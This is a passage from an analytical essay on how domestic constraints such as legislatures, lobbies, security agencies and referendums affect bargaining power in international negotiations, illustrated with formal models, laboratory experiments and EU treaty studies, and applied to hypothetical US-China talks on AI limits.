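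But it doesn't allow her to demand everything. Suppose again that each leader loses one point for every point they fall short of their demand. A's leader demands 80, and B's leader, expecting this, demands 55. If he accepted the 20 points she has left him, he would fall 35 short and lose more than he gained. If she accepted the 45 points he has left her, she would also fall 35 short but still come out 10 points ahead, so she backs down. Her demand left him so little that he could easily commit himself to refusing it.

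In talks on AI limits, a leader might promise voters that the other country will accept strict limits while her own companies carry on as before. The other leader would then lose little by refusing, and he could make an equally firm promise to his own public. A more moderate demand would offer him a deal worth accepting.

Weak promises have little effect on the outcome of negotiations. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies negotiators who try to commit before the talks but may well be free to compromise later. As both sides' power to commit approaches zero, the outcome approaches Nash's solution for ordinary bargaining. Much of what politicians say about foreign negotiations probably commits them only weakly. A leader who promises to "stand up for our companies" has named no number, so her critics will find it hard to show that she fell short.

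### When both commitments hold

Leaders often don't know in advance how much backing down will hurt them. A speech may be forgotten in a week or become the main issue in the next election. Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) includes this uncertainty in the first well-known formal model of Schelling's commitment tactics. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. Each then learns privately how much backing down would hurt, and decides whether to keep the demand or accept the other's offer. Both may find backing down too damaging, and the talks then fail even though both would have welcomed some deals at the start.

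Suppose each leader demands either 50 or 80. Afterwards, each has a 30 percent chance of being unable to back down, and otherwise can do so at no cost. If the demands clash and only one leader is stuck, the other accepts what is left. If neither is stuck, each is equally likely to give way. These are the average results:

| | B demands 50 | B demands 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 50** | A 50, B 50 | A 32, B 59 |
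| **A demands 80** | A 59, B 32 | A 45.5, B 45.5 |

A's leader does better by demanding 80 in either column, and B's leader does better by demanding 80 in either row. So both demand 80, and 9 percent of such talks fail because neither leader can retreat. Neither wants the talks to fail, but each is betting that she will be unable to retreat and the other will be able to.

Stronger commitments can make both sides more cautious. If the chance of being stuck is 60 percent instead of 30, a leader who demands 80 against an opponent who demands 50 gets only about 42 points on average, because the talks fail so often. Two leaders who expect each other to be moderate then have no reason to demand more. Dutta proved a similar result for Crawford's setting. If each bargainer has less than an even chance of being stuck, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock. Above that, equilibria without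 this risk also exist.

The risk of deadlock also depends on when the costs of backing down become known. Dutta points out that in many political disputes, polls and rallies reveal these costs before anyone has to decide whether to concede. When the Indian activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill, for example, nobody knew at first which side the public would take. Hazare then attracted enormous support. He would have lost his credibility by compromising, while the government had less to lose, and it eventually backed down. Dutta also models a case where both sides face the same cost, which can take any value over a wide range, and both can observe it almost exactly before deciding. Deadlock cannot occur in equilibrium in that case.

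But even well-informed bargainers can fail. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes bargaining as at heart a coordination problem, because both sides would accept many deals and each side's best demand depends on what it expects the other to insist on. A later model by Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, partly supports the idea that experience helps. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, while other equilibria involve delay. American and Chinese officials have had little practice negotiating AI limits, so they may have more trouble judging which demands the other side really means.

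#### Waiting for public opinion

A leader may also make a demand before the public has an opinion. *Gambling over Public Opinion* (Basak and Deb 2020) models two parties that make opening demands without knowing what the public will come to think. If the demands clash, the parties can bargain again once opinion has formed, but a party that then scales back its demand loses reputation. The parties may deliberately make incompatible demands, even though they know that at least one of them will lose reputation as a result.

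Each party is gambling that public opinion will move its way and make compromise too damaging for it, leaving the other party to back down. Neither has private information, so neither has anything to exaggerate, and better intelligence gathering would not prevent the deadlock.

AI seems well suited to this kind of gamble, because public opinion about it may still change a lot. A leader who expects a serious accident to turn voters against the technology could make strict demands now, before the public supports them. A leader who expects voters to care more about jobs and growth could refuse all limits in the same way. If two such leaders negotiate with each other and each is right about the voters at home, neither will be able to compromise.

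#### More than two countries

When several countries negotiate at once, the effect of self-imposed commitments depends on whether the agreement needs all of them. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models talks in which each participant can declare that it will reject any proposal that gives it less than a certain amount, and the declaration binds with some probability. If agreement requires unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which the participants waste some of the possible gains. Efficient equilibria exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the number of participants is small enough. Under any majority or supermajority rule short of unanimity, every equilibrium is efficient.

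The likely reason is that a majority can leave out a country that asks for too much, so a country that makes a tough declaration may lose its place in the deal. Leaving a country out is harder when the deal depends on its participation. An agreement on AI limits without the United States or China would do little to restrain the most advanced developers, so each of the two countries has something close to a veto, whatever the formal voting rule.

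### Legislatures, lobbies and security agencies

In the bluffing example, the outcome depended on whether B's belief was above or below one third. That belief will vary with the kind of ratifier a negotiator cites, because a foreign government can check some claims much more easily than others.

A legislature is the easiest constraint to check. Foreign diplomats can read the voting rule, count the parties' seats, study earlier votes and talk to the members. They still have to guess how members will vote on a deal that doesn't exist yet, and its merits are an unreliable guide. Basak quotes an American Political Science Association report noting that members of Congress may reject a compromise they consider an improvement, because activists would denounce it as a sellout.

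Legislators can also stage their opposition. If a president's own party passes an angry resolution a week before the talks, the other side may suspect that she requested it. Opposition is more convincing when it predates the talks or comes from people who gain nothing by helping the president. A VoxEU column criticized Congress for treating trade policy as a purely domestic matter and giving little thought to other countries or to America's reputation. This may be bad for diplomacy, but it makes the constraint more believable, since legislators who aren't thinking about the foreign negotiation are unlikely to be staging their opposition to influence it.

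An industry lobby has no vote, so its power to block a deal comes from what it might do to a leader who ignores it, such as funding her opponents or moving investment abroad. Dutta names lobbying groups as an important source of the costs elected leaders face for backing down, and gives the American fights over the debt ceiling as an example. The other side can see the lobby's advertisements and open letters, but not how much the leader fears the lobby. She may have overruled it many times on other matters. But large technology companies often do business in both countries, so a foreign government may be able to ask them directly what terms they could accept.

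A claim that a security agency objects is the hardest to check. Suppose a negotiator says that her country's intelligence service will not allow foreign inspectors into its data centres because they would see military work. The other side cannot ask for the evidence, since the evidence is what the agency wants to hide. The agency's head also works for the country's leader, who can usually overrule or dismiss him. The other side will wonder why the leader hasn't done so, and whether the leader ordered the objection.

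She may reasonably answer that the agency could leak damaging information or turn friendly legislators against her, and some security services have enough independent power to bring down a leader. But a negotiator who invented the objection would give the same answer. If the other side puts the chance that the objection is real below the threshold, a truthful negotiator loses the deal.

The leader can make the objection more convincing by making it public. If the agency persuades a legislative committee to write a ban on foreign inspections into law, the other side can read the law, and the leader can no longer lift the ban alone. An objection that the agency published years before the talks is also more convincing than one that appeared last week. Both methods have drawbacks, though. A public ban, for example, is hard to undo if the leader later finds that she needs inspections to check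 whether the other country is complying.

A legislature that wants a better deal can be satisfied with more of almost anything its members value. If an agency objects to inspectors because they could expose secrets, however, a concession on chip exports does not address its objection. The other side may therefore look for a less intrusive way to check compliance instead of offering more. The agency's objection can keep inspectors out of the agreement without improving the other terms.

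### How the other side can respond

A government that hears about a domestic constraint on the other side can try to find out whether the constraint is real, weaken it or go around it, instead of simply believing the claim or calling the bluff.

#### Asking for authority first

The other side can refuse to negotiate until the ratifier says what it will accept. In the bluffing example with p = 0.2, B gets 48 points on average if it has to guess whether the negotiator is constrained. If it knew, it would offer 60 to a constrained negotiator and 40 to a free one, and would get 56 on average. An honest negotiator would also gain, because she would get 60 instead of no deal. A negotiator's refusal to seek a mandate suggests that she is bluffing but doesn't prove it, because an honest leader may also want to avoid an early fight at home.

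The best-known arrangement of this sort is fast-track authority in American trade policy. Congress lets the president negotiate trade agreements and keeps only the right to approve or reject the result, without amendment (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, *Fast Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations*, 2007). According to the Heritage Foundation's *Fast Track Negotiating Authority*, presidents of both parties used it for five major agreements between 1979 and 1994, including the North American Free Trade Agreement. Heritage, which was campaigning for fast track, also argued that no country would begin serious trade talks with a president who lacked it.

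Celik, Karabay and McLaren (2020), in *Fast-track authority*, offer a reason why a trading partner might insist on fast track, under which Congress gives up the right to amend a trade agreement before talks begin. When companies in the partner country expect an agreement, they start preparing for the American market, for instance by improving their products to suit American consumers. By the time Congress votes, the partner has more to lose from failure than it had when the talks began. If Congress could still amend the agreement, it could use this to demand better terms. A partner that foresees this will not negotiate without fast track, and in that case fast track leaves both countries better off.

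Something similar could happen with AI limits if one country has to pause a training project or disclose technical information before the other country's legislature votes. The first country cannot recover the lost time or make the information secret again, so its position is weaker if the legislature then asks for more. It therefore has good reason to demand in advance that the legislature hold a yes-or-no vote, or to postpone its own concessions until after ratification.

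Prior authority leaves the constraint in place, because the legislature can still reject the deal. It may even strengthen a negotiator who was telling the truth, because if the legislature writes its minimum terms into the mandate, she has a public document to show the other side. The authority is also not always secure. In 2008, after President George W. Bush had submitted a trade agreement with Colombia, the House of Representatives suspended the fast-track timetable for voting on it.

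#### Going to the ratifier

The other side can also try to change the ratifier's mind. In the 100-point example, B gains 10 points if it persuades A's legislature to accept 50 instead of 60, so it should be willing to put in effort worth up to 10 points. Legislators are fairly easy to reach, and some may want the agreement for their own reasons. Companies are often easier to reach than legislators. But foreign diplomats can hardly lobby another country's intelligence service, so its objection is hard to remove as well as hard to check. Open lobbying by a foreign government may also offend the public and strengthen opposition to the agreement.

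Side payments are a more direct method. The people who object to a deal may care about something the other side can easily give. If B can win over a hostile industry in A with market access worth 4 points to B, and the legislature then accepts a deal worth 50 to B, B keeps 46 points rather than 40. A's own leader can do the same with a domestic subsidy. But once a government has made a side payment to remove one obstacle, negotiators have a reason to claim there are others, which brings back the bluffing problem. A cautious government would make the payment only after the legislature has approved the deal.

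#### Avoiding the vote

The last possibility is a form of agreement that doesn't need the ratifier's consent, such as a joint declaration or matching promises by the two leaders instead of a treaty. A negotiator who said that only her senate was preventing a deal then has to accept the terms or find another excuse.

This gives the other side a less durable deal, because a new leader usually needs no one else's approval to drop a promise that a predecessor made alone. In the bluffing example, an informal deal that gives B 60 points is better for B than a treaty that gives it 40 only if B thinks the informal deal has more than a two-thirds chance of lasting long enough to deliver them. B might accept those odds for a channel for incident notices, because it loses little if the channel lapses. It would have more reason to hesitate over a long pause in AI development, because it could comply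 for years before a new leader abandoned the deal.

A leader who avoids the legislature when signing an AI agreement may still need it later to put some of the limits into effect. She can promise on her own authority how her armed forces will use AI, but she may need a new law to make private companies submit to testing. If so, the legislature can keep her from carrying out the agreement by refusing to pass that law.

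## What laboratory experiments show

How much a constraint helps a negotiator depends on how people bargain, which experimenters can observe. An ideal test of the Schelling conjecture would randomly assign pairs of people to one of two versions of the same negotiation. In one version, both negotiators could agree to any terms they liked. In the other, one negotiator would need a third person's approval for any deal, and everyone would know this. The experimenter could then compare the negotiators' shares and the number of failed talks across the two versions.

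In the best-known experiments, economists have mostly studied limits that bargainers set for themselves or that a principal sets for an agent before the talks. They have also programmed some players never to yield. Psychologists have studied negotiators who have to answer to a group. These experiments test important parts of Schelling's argument, including whether a limit wins concessions and whether the other side has to see it. They don't show what happens when a ratifier with her own preferences votes on a finished agreement.

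### Agents with limits

Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, came closest. People who bargain face to face in a laboratory rarely miss a good deal, while real negotiations often seem to break down. Schotter and colleagues attributed the difference to the fact that real bargaining usually takes place between agents, so they compared principals who met in person with principals who sent an agent.

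*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) describes an experiment in which principals could bargain through agents. A principal had two minutes alone with the agent to discuss strategy and could set a binding limit on the price. The agent then bargained for the principal. The two sides had different information about what the deal was worth. Talks failed about 6 percent of the time when the principals met face to face and roughly 15 percent when they used agents.

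How principals paid their agents made surprisingly little difference. Unlike agents on commission, those on a fixed fee have no stake in getting a good price, but principals made up for this by giving them tighter limits. The limits were the main cause of the breakdowns.

Putnam's argument predicts this increase in failed talks. Suppose a bargainer gets 50 of 100 points from each deal and nothing when talks fail. With a 6 percent failure rate, she averages 47 points. With a 15 percent failure rate, she needs a little over 55 points per deal to do as well. In a version where principals could consult their agents four times, the side with an agent got an even larger share. But principals also gave advice in these private conversations, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the limit.

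The principal in this experiment also wanted a deal and would receive the money herself, so she was more like the board of directors in Schelling's house example than like a hostile senate.

The 2022 experiment used a simpler game, the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In this experiment, the proposer instructed an agent who had no money at stake, and the agent made the offer. Depending on the version, the instruction was an exact offer, a suggestion, a maximum or a minimum.

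The maximum is the interesting case, because it lets the agent truthfully say that she can go no higher than a certain amount. Responders knew what kind of instruction the agent had, but not the number. The lowest offer they would accept was statistically the same in every version, so knowing that the agent had some maximum didn't make them settle for less. (Each version had only about forty participants per role or setting, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.)

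Every negotiator has limits, and a counterpart who hears that one exists still doesn't know whether the current offer has reached it. An American negotiator who reminds her counterpart that the Senate must approve a treaty conveys little unless the counterpart can also work out what the Senate would accept.

The agents treated a limit mostly as a hint about what the proposer wanted. When a maximum left them room to choose, they offered about as much as they would after a suggestion of the same amount. A limit can therefore influence a negotiator's offers even when it doesn't bind her.

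### A minimum that the other side can see

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of visibility. Pairs of people divided €12 in whole euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

In the basic version, the responder stated the lowest offer she would accept, and the proposer made an offer without seeing this number. In another version, the proposer saw the minimum before making an offer, and the responder could later raise it but not lower it. In the last version, both players set minimums at the same time and saw each other's before the proposer made an offer.

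If people care only about money, the visible minimum should reverse the outcome completely. A proposer who can't see the minimum should offer nothing or next to nothing, because a responder gains nothing by refusing. A responder with a visible minimum should demand €10, leaving the proposer the €2 he would get anyway. The prediction is the same when both can commit, because the proposer has no use for a commitment. He can wait to see the responder's minimum and take the rest. People behaved differently:

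| Version | Predicted split (proposer, responder) | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Responder's minimum hidden | €12, €0 | Proposers took the larger share, and responders often rejected low offers |
| Responder's minimum visible | €2, €10 | Responders demanded about half, or a little more |
| Both minimums visible | €2, €10 | Both demanded about half |

A visible and binding minimum helped responders, as Schelling argued, but it mostly brought them up to an equal share. They used their advantage less aggressively than proposers used theirs in the basic version, although the two positions offer the same incentives. Chlaß and Miettinen think the best explanations are reciprocity and a belief that both sides should have equal opportunities.

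The constraint also made negotiations less likely to fail. In later rounds, nearly all the pairs in both commitment versions reached a deal, while responders in the basic version still rejected a significant number of offers. A proposer who can see that the responder insists on €6 doesn't have to guess whether she would take €4. In the experiment by Schotter and colleagues, where the two sides had different information about the value of a deal, limits made failure more likely.

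The obvious equal split of €12 also helped players avoid incompatible demands. When both could commit, most chose half. Two governments negotiating over chip exports and inspections have no obvious midpoint, and each may sincerely believe that its own demand is the fair one.

#### Half-hearted commitments

Nobody in that experiment could back down. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose the penalty for backing down. For example, a responder might insist on 60 points out of 100 and set a penalty of 20 for taking less. If the proposer then offers 50, the responder does better to accept and keep 30 after the penalty than to refuse and get nothing. With a penalty of 60, she would lose points by accepting, so her threat to refuse is credible.

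Proposers conceded more to credible commitments, but responders often chose penalties that were too small to make their commitments credible.

The two experiments differ on whether people allow for the risk of deadlock. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, responders didn't change their commitments when they learned that the proposer had made one. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, responders kept closer to half when the proposer could commit too. This evidence is too mixed to assume that one government will moderate its demands because the other has committed itself.

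#### Learning to use a constraint

Schelling's tactic is counterintuitive, and people need time to discover it. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, studied this with 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen. Player A demanded a share of 100 points, then player B made a demand. If the two demands totaled more than 100, both players got nothing.

If B sees A's demand before making his own, he is in a weak position. When A demands 80, the best B can do is ask for the remaining 20, and A knows this. In one version of the game, B could choose in advance not to see A's demand, and A would know about this choice. A could then no longer count on B to adjust, and the natural outcome was for each to ask for half. When B chose not to see the demand, he was like a government that cannot respond to a foreign demand because its legislature has gone home.

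Players in B's position learned to refuse the information over the game's fifteen rounds, but slowly. In other versions, A couldn't observe B's choice, so B gained nothing by staying ignorant, and players learned much faster that they should look. Poulsen suggests that people start out believing that more information is always better, and give up that belief only after losing money.

Worries about fairness probably don't explain the delay, because refusing to look led to an equal split. Participants seem to have had trouble seeing that ignorance could be useful. Diplomats have more training than these participants, but they can't practise an AI agreement over fifteen quick rounds.

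#### When the other side cannot see

A constraint that the other side can't see can be worse than no constraint. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had players in an ultimatum game use delegates. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary of the results, a delegate benefited the side that sent him, whether proposer or responder, when the other side could see his incentives. But when a responder's delegation was unobserved, the responder's share fell. Proposers thought a delegate would be more willing than his principal to accept a tough offer.

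This result goes further than Schelling's warning that a hidden constraint gains the negotiator nothing. In this experiment, the other side could not see the constraint and made an unfavourable guess instead. A government that sends an envoy with a strict but secret mandate could have the same problem, especially if the envoy seems eager for a deal.

### Shifting the blame

Fershtman and Gneezy also found that proposers in the ultimatum game got a larger share when they used delegates, whether they had to use them or chose to. Commitment doesn't explain this gain, because the proposer's offer is final whoever makes it. One likely reason is that responders found it harder to blame the proposer for a low offer. Another is that they didn't want to punish the delegate.

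This makes real negotiations harder to interpret. When a president says that her senate insists on a certain term, the other side may give way because it believes she can't concede, or because it no longer takes the demand as an insult. Only the first explanation supports the Schelling conjecture, and the final terms could look the same under both.

If delegation works partly by shifting blame, people have a reason to pretend that someone else made the decision. Sutan and Vranceanu, in *Lying about Delegation*, tested whether they do, with 255 participants in Dijon. A proposer with 200 units to share could let a delegate choose whether to give the responder 80 units or 30, or he could decide himself. If he decided himself, he could offer 80 and admit that the choice was his, or offer 30 and falsely claim that the delegate had chosen. The responder could not check the claim.

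An honest proposer who made his own decision kept 120 units. A liar kept 160 if the responder accepted, after paying the delegate 10 to take the blame. If responders always accept the better offer, lying earns more only when they accept the worse one more than 75 percent of the time. In a simpler game without delegates, responders accepted an offer of 30 only 54 percent of the time, so the false excuse had to raise the acceptance rate considerably for lying to earn more.

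Responders accepted poor offers more readily when proposers could lie, and dishonest proposers earned more on average than proposers who could not lie. Many proposers told the truth anyway, and Sutan and Vranceanu argue that this made lying worthwhile, because responders would have no reason to believe the message if everybody lied.

Responders were most willing to accept poor offers in a version where delegates could refuse to act as scapegoats, and a fifth of delegates did refuse. An excuse is presumably easier to believe when someone else has to go along with it. This suggests that a negotiator's claim about a domestic constraint will be more convincing if she names a person or body free to contradict her. An opposition senator, for example, could publicly deny objecting to an AI treaty.

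In the main game, a proposer who admitted making the decision himself could offer only 80, so the game doesn't show how often responders would have accepted 30 from an honest proposer. The 54 percent figure comes from a separate session with just 24 people.

#### Agents who want any deal

Delegation can also make negotiators softer. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), proposers hired agents who competed for the work. Offers were significantly higher when proposers had to use these agents than when they bargained on their own.

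An earlier experiment by Hamman and others found the opposite in a game where the recipient couldn't refuse. As *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* describes it, principals gradually shifted to the agents who gave away the least, and recipients received less and less. Choy and colleagues conclude that the results of delegation depend on whether the other side can reject an offer and on the agent's contract.

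An agent's contract could affect what the agent offers. Suppose the other side accepts an offer of 30 points out of 100 four times in five, and always accepts 50. The principal averages 56 points if the offer is 30, and gets 50 if it is 50. But an agent who earns a flat fee for each completed deal would rather offer 50, because the fee is then certain.

A diplomat whose career depends on returning with a signed AI agreement is in a similar position. A strict mandate from home might stop her from conceding too much, but it would only correct a weakness created by sending a delegate. Her country might have done just as well if its leader had negotiated in person.

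### Imitating people who never yield

In the experiments described so far, the bargainers either had real limits or made a single claim about them. In longer negotiations, someone without a constraint can also act as if she had one by refusing every offer.

The theory behind this assumes that a few people really will not yield. Suppose one player in five always insists on 60 points out of 100, and ordinary players who imitate them have a 50 percent chance of giving in each round. After one refusal, the chance that a player is truly stubborn rises from 20 percent to 33 percent, and after a second it rises to 50 percent. Each refusal makes the pretense more convincing, so the other side becomes more inclined to concede.

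Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested this situation in the laboratory by adding players who were obstinate in their demands. Real participants imitated them, though some instead opened with demands modest enough to give an obstinate player what she wanted.

Stubbornness works against people who concede at the start. But participants made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicted, and their standoffs lasted longer, so delay could erase much of what an imitator hoped to win. Embrey and colleagues show that a reputation for toughness affects bargaining even when most people don't have the constraint they are imitating, but not that imitation reliably leaves people better off.

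Being unable to concede gives a negotiator less leverage if the other side has an alternative to a deal. In *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types*, Heggedal, Helland and Våge Knutsen (2022) compared games with and without inflexible robot players, and with and without an outside option, a payment that a player could take by leaving the talks.

If each side in the 100-point example has an outside option worth 45, the options shouldn't matter between two ordinary players, who can each get 50 by agreeing. But a player who becomes convinced that his opponent will never accept less than 60 can expect only 40 from a deal, so he leaves. The opponent then gets 45, which is less than the 50 she would have had by being reasonable. If she was only pretending to be stubborn, she has no reason to keep pretending.

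Heggedal and colleagues found that outside options had a large effect when the robots were present, in line with this reasoning. Without outside options, players again seemed to understand the value of a stubborn reputation.

A government's outside option is what it gets without a deal. A government that cites a domestic constraint, real or pretended, should win more from a country that badly needs an agreement than from one that would do almost as well without it. If China expected to gain very little from shared AI limits, a convincing American claim that the Senate would reject concessions would be more likely to end the talks than to improve the American terms.

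### Negotiators with constituents

In the economic experiments, a negotiator's limit is usually a number. Psychologists have studied a vaguer pressure, that of having to face the people one represents. This is closer to the position of a leader who needs no ratification vote but still has supporters to satisfy.

In *Accountability to Constituents* (1984), Ben-Yoav and Pruitt studied negotiations in which the two sides could increase their joint gain by trading concessions on different issues. They varied how accountable negotiators were to their constituents and whether negotiators expected to cooperate with the other side in future. Accountability made negotiators more contentious and lowered the joint gain when they did not expect future cooperation, but raised the joint gain when they did.

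A possible explanation is that accountable negotiators try harder to impress the people at home. They do this by looking tough if they see the other side only as an opponent, but they have more reason to look for a deal that both groups will like if they will have to work with the other side later. American and Chinese negotiators who expect to run an incident channel together for years might therefore react differently to domestic pressure than negotiators who expect a single confrontation over chips.

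These results concern the total gain, while Schelling's argument is about how the two sides divide it. A negotiator could easily win a larger share of a smaller total. If two accountable negotiators reach a deal worth 80 points instead of 100, one of them would need more than 62.5 percent of it to beat the 50 points from an equal split of 100.

Constituents also disagree with each other. Steinel and colleagues found in *When Constituencies Speak in Multiple Tongues* (2009) that hawkish members influenced their representative more than their numbers would justify. Even a hawkish minority could make a representative more competitive. Aaldering and De Dreu reported a similar imbalance between hawks and doves in *Why Hawks Fly Higher than Doves* (2012).

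If the same is true of governments, a negotiator may act as though she were more constrained than she is. A few angry legislators could make her refuse terms that would easily have passed. But the conjecture also requires the other side to concede because of her toughness, and a foreign government that can count votes may see that those legislators cannot block the deal.

### Applying the results to governments

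These experiments involve small amounts of money. Poulsen's participants earned about $31 on average for a 45-minute session, and pairs in the 2025 experiment had €12 to divide. A person who rejects €2 out of €12 gives up very little to punish a greedy proposer. A government could be readier to accept an unequal split, because it may give up a great deal by rejecting a bad but useful safety agreement.

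Fairness matters a lot in the laboratory. Proposers in ultimatum games typically offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders are very likely to reject offers of 20 percent or less. This may be why responders with visible minimums got about half and not much more. Leaders also resent unfair treatment, and their voters may resent it even more. But experimental participants are strangers with no prior claim to the money, while governments have histories, different levels of power and investments to protect, so an equal division of the gains from an AI agreement may not seem fair to either side.

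Another difference probably makes constraints look more useful in experiments than they are in real negotiations. When an experimenter announces that a player cannot accept less than €6, the other player has no reason to doubt it. A computer enforces the rule, and nobody can lobby to change it or wait for it to change. A foreign government cannot be that sure what a legislature will accept. The experiments on false delegation and imitation allow for more doubt, but their participants still know the rules and the possible payoffs.

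Also, most participants were students or online volunteers. Professional diplomats may recognize commitment tactics sooner and resist them better, but they may also have more practice at using them, so it is hard to say which way this difference changes the results.

Most of the economic experiments involve only one issue, usually money, and whatever one side gains the other loses. A tougher ratifier is most likely to help her negotiator in this setting. The experiments leave out the danger in Humphreys' model that the other side will win the ratifier's vote with a concession on a different issue. That danger is relevant to talks about AI limits, which would cover testing, inspection and exports together.

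## What statistical studies of real negotiations show

Researchers cannot randomly assign hostile parliaments to governments in real talks, so the available studies compare governments whose parliaments and voters already differ. Most cover the European Union, whose member states bargain constantly and ratify treaties under different rules. Parliaments and voters reluctant to ratify seem to have helped some governments in talks over EU treaties, though the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. They made little difference in everyday EU lawmaking.

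### Measuring who won

Researchers measure bargaining success by placing each government's opening position on a scale for each disputed issue. They then place the final text on the same scales and measure how far it is from each government's position. Many also measure how far each position was from an earlier draft or the existing rules, to see whether the text moved towards a government during the talks or was close to its position from the start.

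Measuring success by the distance between a government's opening position and the outcome treats the opening position as what the government really wanted, but negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get. Suppose one government would be content with 60 points, demands 80 and gets 60, while another demands 60 in separate talks and gets 55. By this measure the second government did better, because it fell 5 points short of its demand and the first fell 20 points short, even though the first got everything it was hoping for.

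A constraint may also change a government's opening position. König and Slapin (2004) acknowledge in *Bringing Parliaments Back In* that governments may already allow for their parliaments when they decide what to ask for. Part of the constraint's effect is then hidden in the opening position.

Interviews can reduce these problems. *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, by Schneider, Finke and Bailer, uses a large data set on EU laws. To build it, researchers interviewed more than 150 officials who had followed the talks closely. They held the interviews before the final decision where possible, so that the officials couldn't adjust their accounts to fit the result. But even a well-placed official may mistake a bluff for a real position.

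Issues left off the agenda are harder to account for. EU leaders had removed enlargement and the next long-term budget from the agenda of the Amsterdam treaty conference before it opened, so a study of that conference can't show who would have won on either. Similarly, a study of AI negotiations that scored only what Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 would miss chip exports, which weren't on the agenda.

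Failed talks usually leave no text to score. If constrained governments get 60 points in eight negotiations out of ten and nothing in the other two, they average 48, slightly less than a government that always settles for 50. A data set of signed agreements would omit the two failures and show constrained governments averaging 60, compared with 50 for the other government.

### The Amsterdam treaty

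The best-known test concerns the Amsterdam treaty of 1997, which revised the EU's founding treaties. All fifteen member states had to ratify it, and they were nervous because Danish voters had rejected the previous treaty, Maastricht, in 1992.

*In View of Ratification* (Hug and König, 2002) measures how far each government's positions were from the draft and final treaties on 79 issues, using positions recorded by a European Parliament task force. Hug and König scored positions from 0, for no further integration, to 1, for the most integrationist option, and added up the gaps. Denmark was 50.25 points from the draft treaty and 18.75 points from the final one, a gain of 31.5 points. The average gain was about 13 points.

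The draft proposed more integration on almost everything, and seven governments preferred the existing rules to it. The negotiators made it acceptable by dropping 39 issues. Nine of the proposals were for new EU policies on subjects such as tourism and energy. Fourteen of the fifteen governments preferred the existing rules to this group, and the negotiators dropped eight of the nine.

To measure domestic constraints, Hug and König identified the party in each parliament whose votes would decide ratification under that country's rules. They used a 1997 opinion survey to estimate what that party wanted in six broad areas. If fewer than half of the party's supporters favored EU action in an area, Hug and König counted the parliament as preferring the existing rules there.

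| Who preferred the existing rules in an area | Estimated gain per area (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Government and parliament | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| Government only | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Parliament only | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The first two rows are the useful comparison for the Schelling conjecture. For a reluctant government, having a reluctant parliament as well was associated with about 6 more points per area, a large effect given that the average country gained 13 in total. But the estimates rest on only fifteen countries and have large standard errors.

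The study's scoring also favors reluctant governments. When an issue drops out of the draft, every government that opposed it gains up to one point, even if that government did nothing to get the issue removed, and every government that wanted it loses up to one point. The conference dropped half the issues, so reluctant governments were bound to score well.

This makes the last row puzzling. If only the parliament was reluctant, the government wanted the proposals in that area, so dropping them should count as a loss for it. Yet these governments gained almost as much as the ones in the row above. Hug and König added up each country's gains across all issues, so a reluctant parliament in one area may simply indicate that the country was sceptical in general.

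Hug and König also compare Denmark with Germany, which in their view had rather similar preferences. Denmark gained 31.5 points and Germany 14.75. The Danish parliament was reluctant in three areas and the German parliament in one, which fits Schelling's argument. But the countries' preferences can explain the difference in gains without any effect from parliament. By the same scores, Denmark preferred the existing rules to the draft by 21.5 points and Germany by 10.5, so Denmark disliked the draft about twice as much and gained about twice as much when the negotiators cut it.

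The scores also weight every issue equally, because Hug and König had no data on how much each government cared about each issue. If a country gave way on defense and won on animal welfare, the loss and the gain would cancel out.

Slapin (2006) complained that studies of these conferences proposed competing theories without testing them against one another. The complaint also applies to the estimates in the table, because they do not account for a country's size or wealth.

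All fifteen countries ratified the treaty. This could be because governments had removed whatever their parliaments might reject, or because the parliaments had never been much of a threat.

#### Parliaments as a source of patience

König and Slapin returned to the same conference and added 170 issues about EU institutions and procedures. They used a model of alternating offers, in which patience again brings a better deal. They measured a country's patience as the share of issue areas in which its parliament was reluctant. Finland's parliament was reluctant in five areas out of six, so Finland scored 0.83. The European Parliament had no ratifier to answer to and scored zero. In a game between these two, the model puts the treaty 83 percent of the way from the European Parliament's position to Finland's.

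On policy questions, this prediction was closer to the actual treaty than those of models in which either the European Parliament or the Dutch government, which was chairing the talks, made a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. It missed by 0.70 units on König and Slapin's map of positions, compared with 1.24 and 1.43 for the other two. They conclude that constraints can be a more important source of power than the right to make the first offer.

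But they assumed that reluctant parliaments make governments patient, and the exercise only tests how well that assumption fits one treaty. Any model that predicted an outcome closer to a sceptical country's position would have done fairly well on a treaty that sceptics had cut in half. On institutional questions the patience models lost their advantage. The best of them missed by 1.09 units, while the simple proposals missed by 1.01 and 1.03.

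König and Slapin also looked at governments that favored integration but needed the votes of a party that didn't. Governments only moderately in favor, like Austria and Denmark, did well, while enthusiasts, like France and Italy, mostly did badly. This resembles Milner and Rosendorff's prediction that a ratifier helps only if its preferences aren't too far from the negotiator's. With so few countries, though, luck is a serious rival explanation. A moderate government already stands near the likely compromise, so it will end up close to the final text whether or not it has any power.

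### Referendums and public promises

The next big test was the EU's Constitutional Treaty, which 25 governments negotiated in 2003 and 2004. During the talks, several announced that they would hold a referendum on the result. Most of these governments weren't legally required to hold one, so they were creating a constraint, whatever their motives. Britain announced its referendum in April 2004, two months before the talks ended. France announced its own only in July, too late to gain anything from it in the talks.

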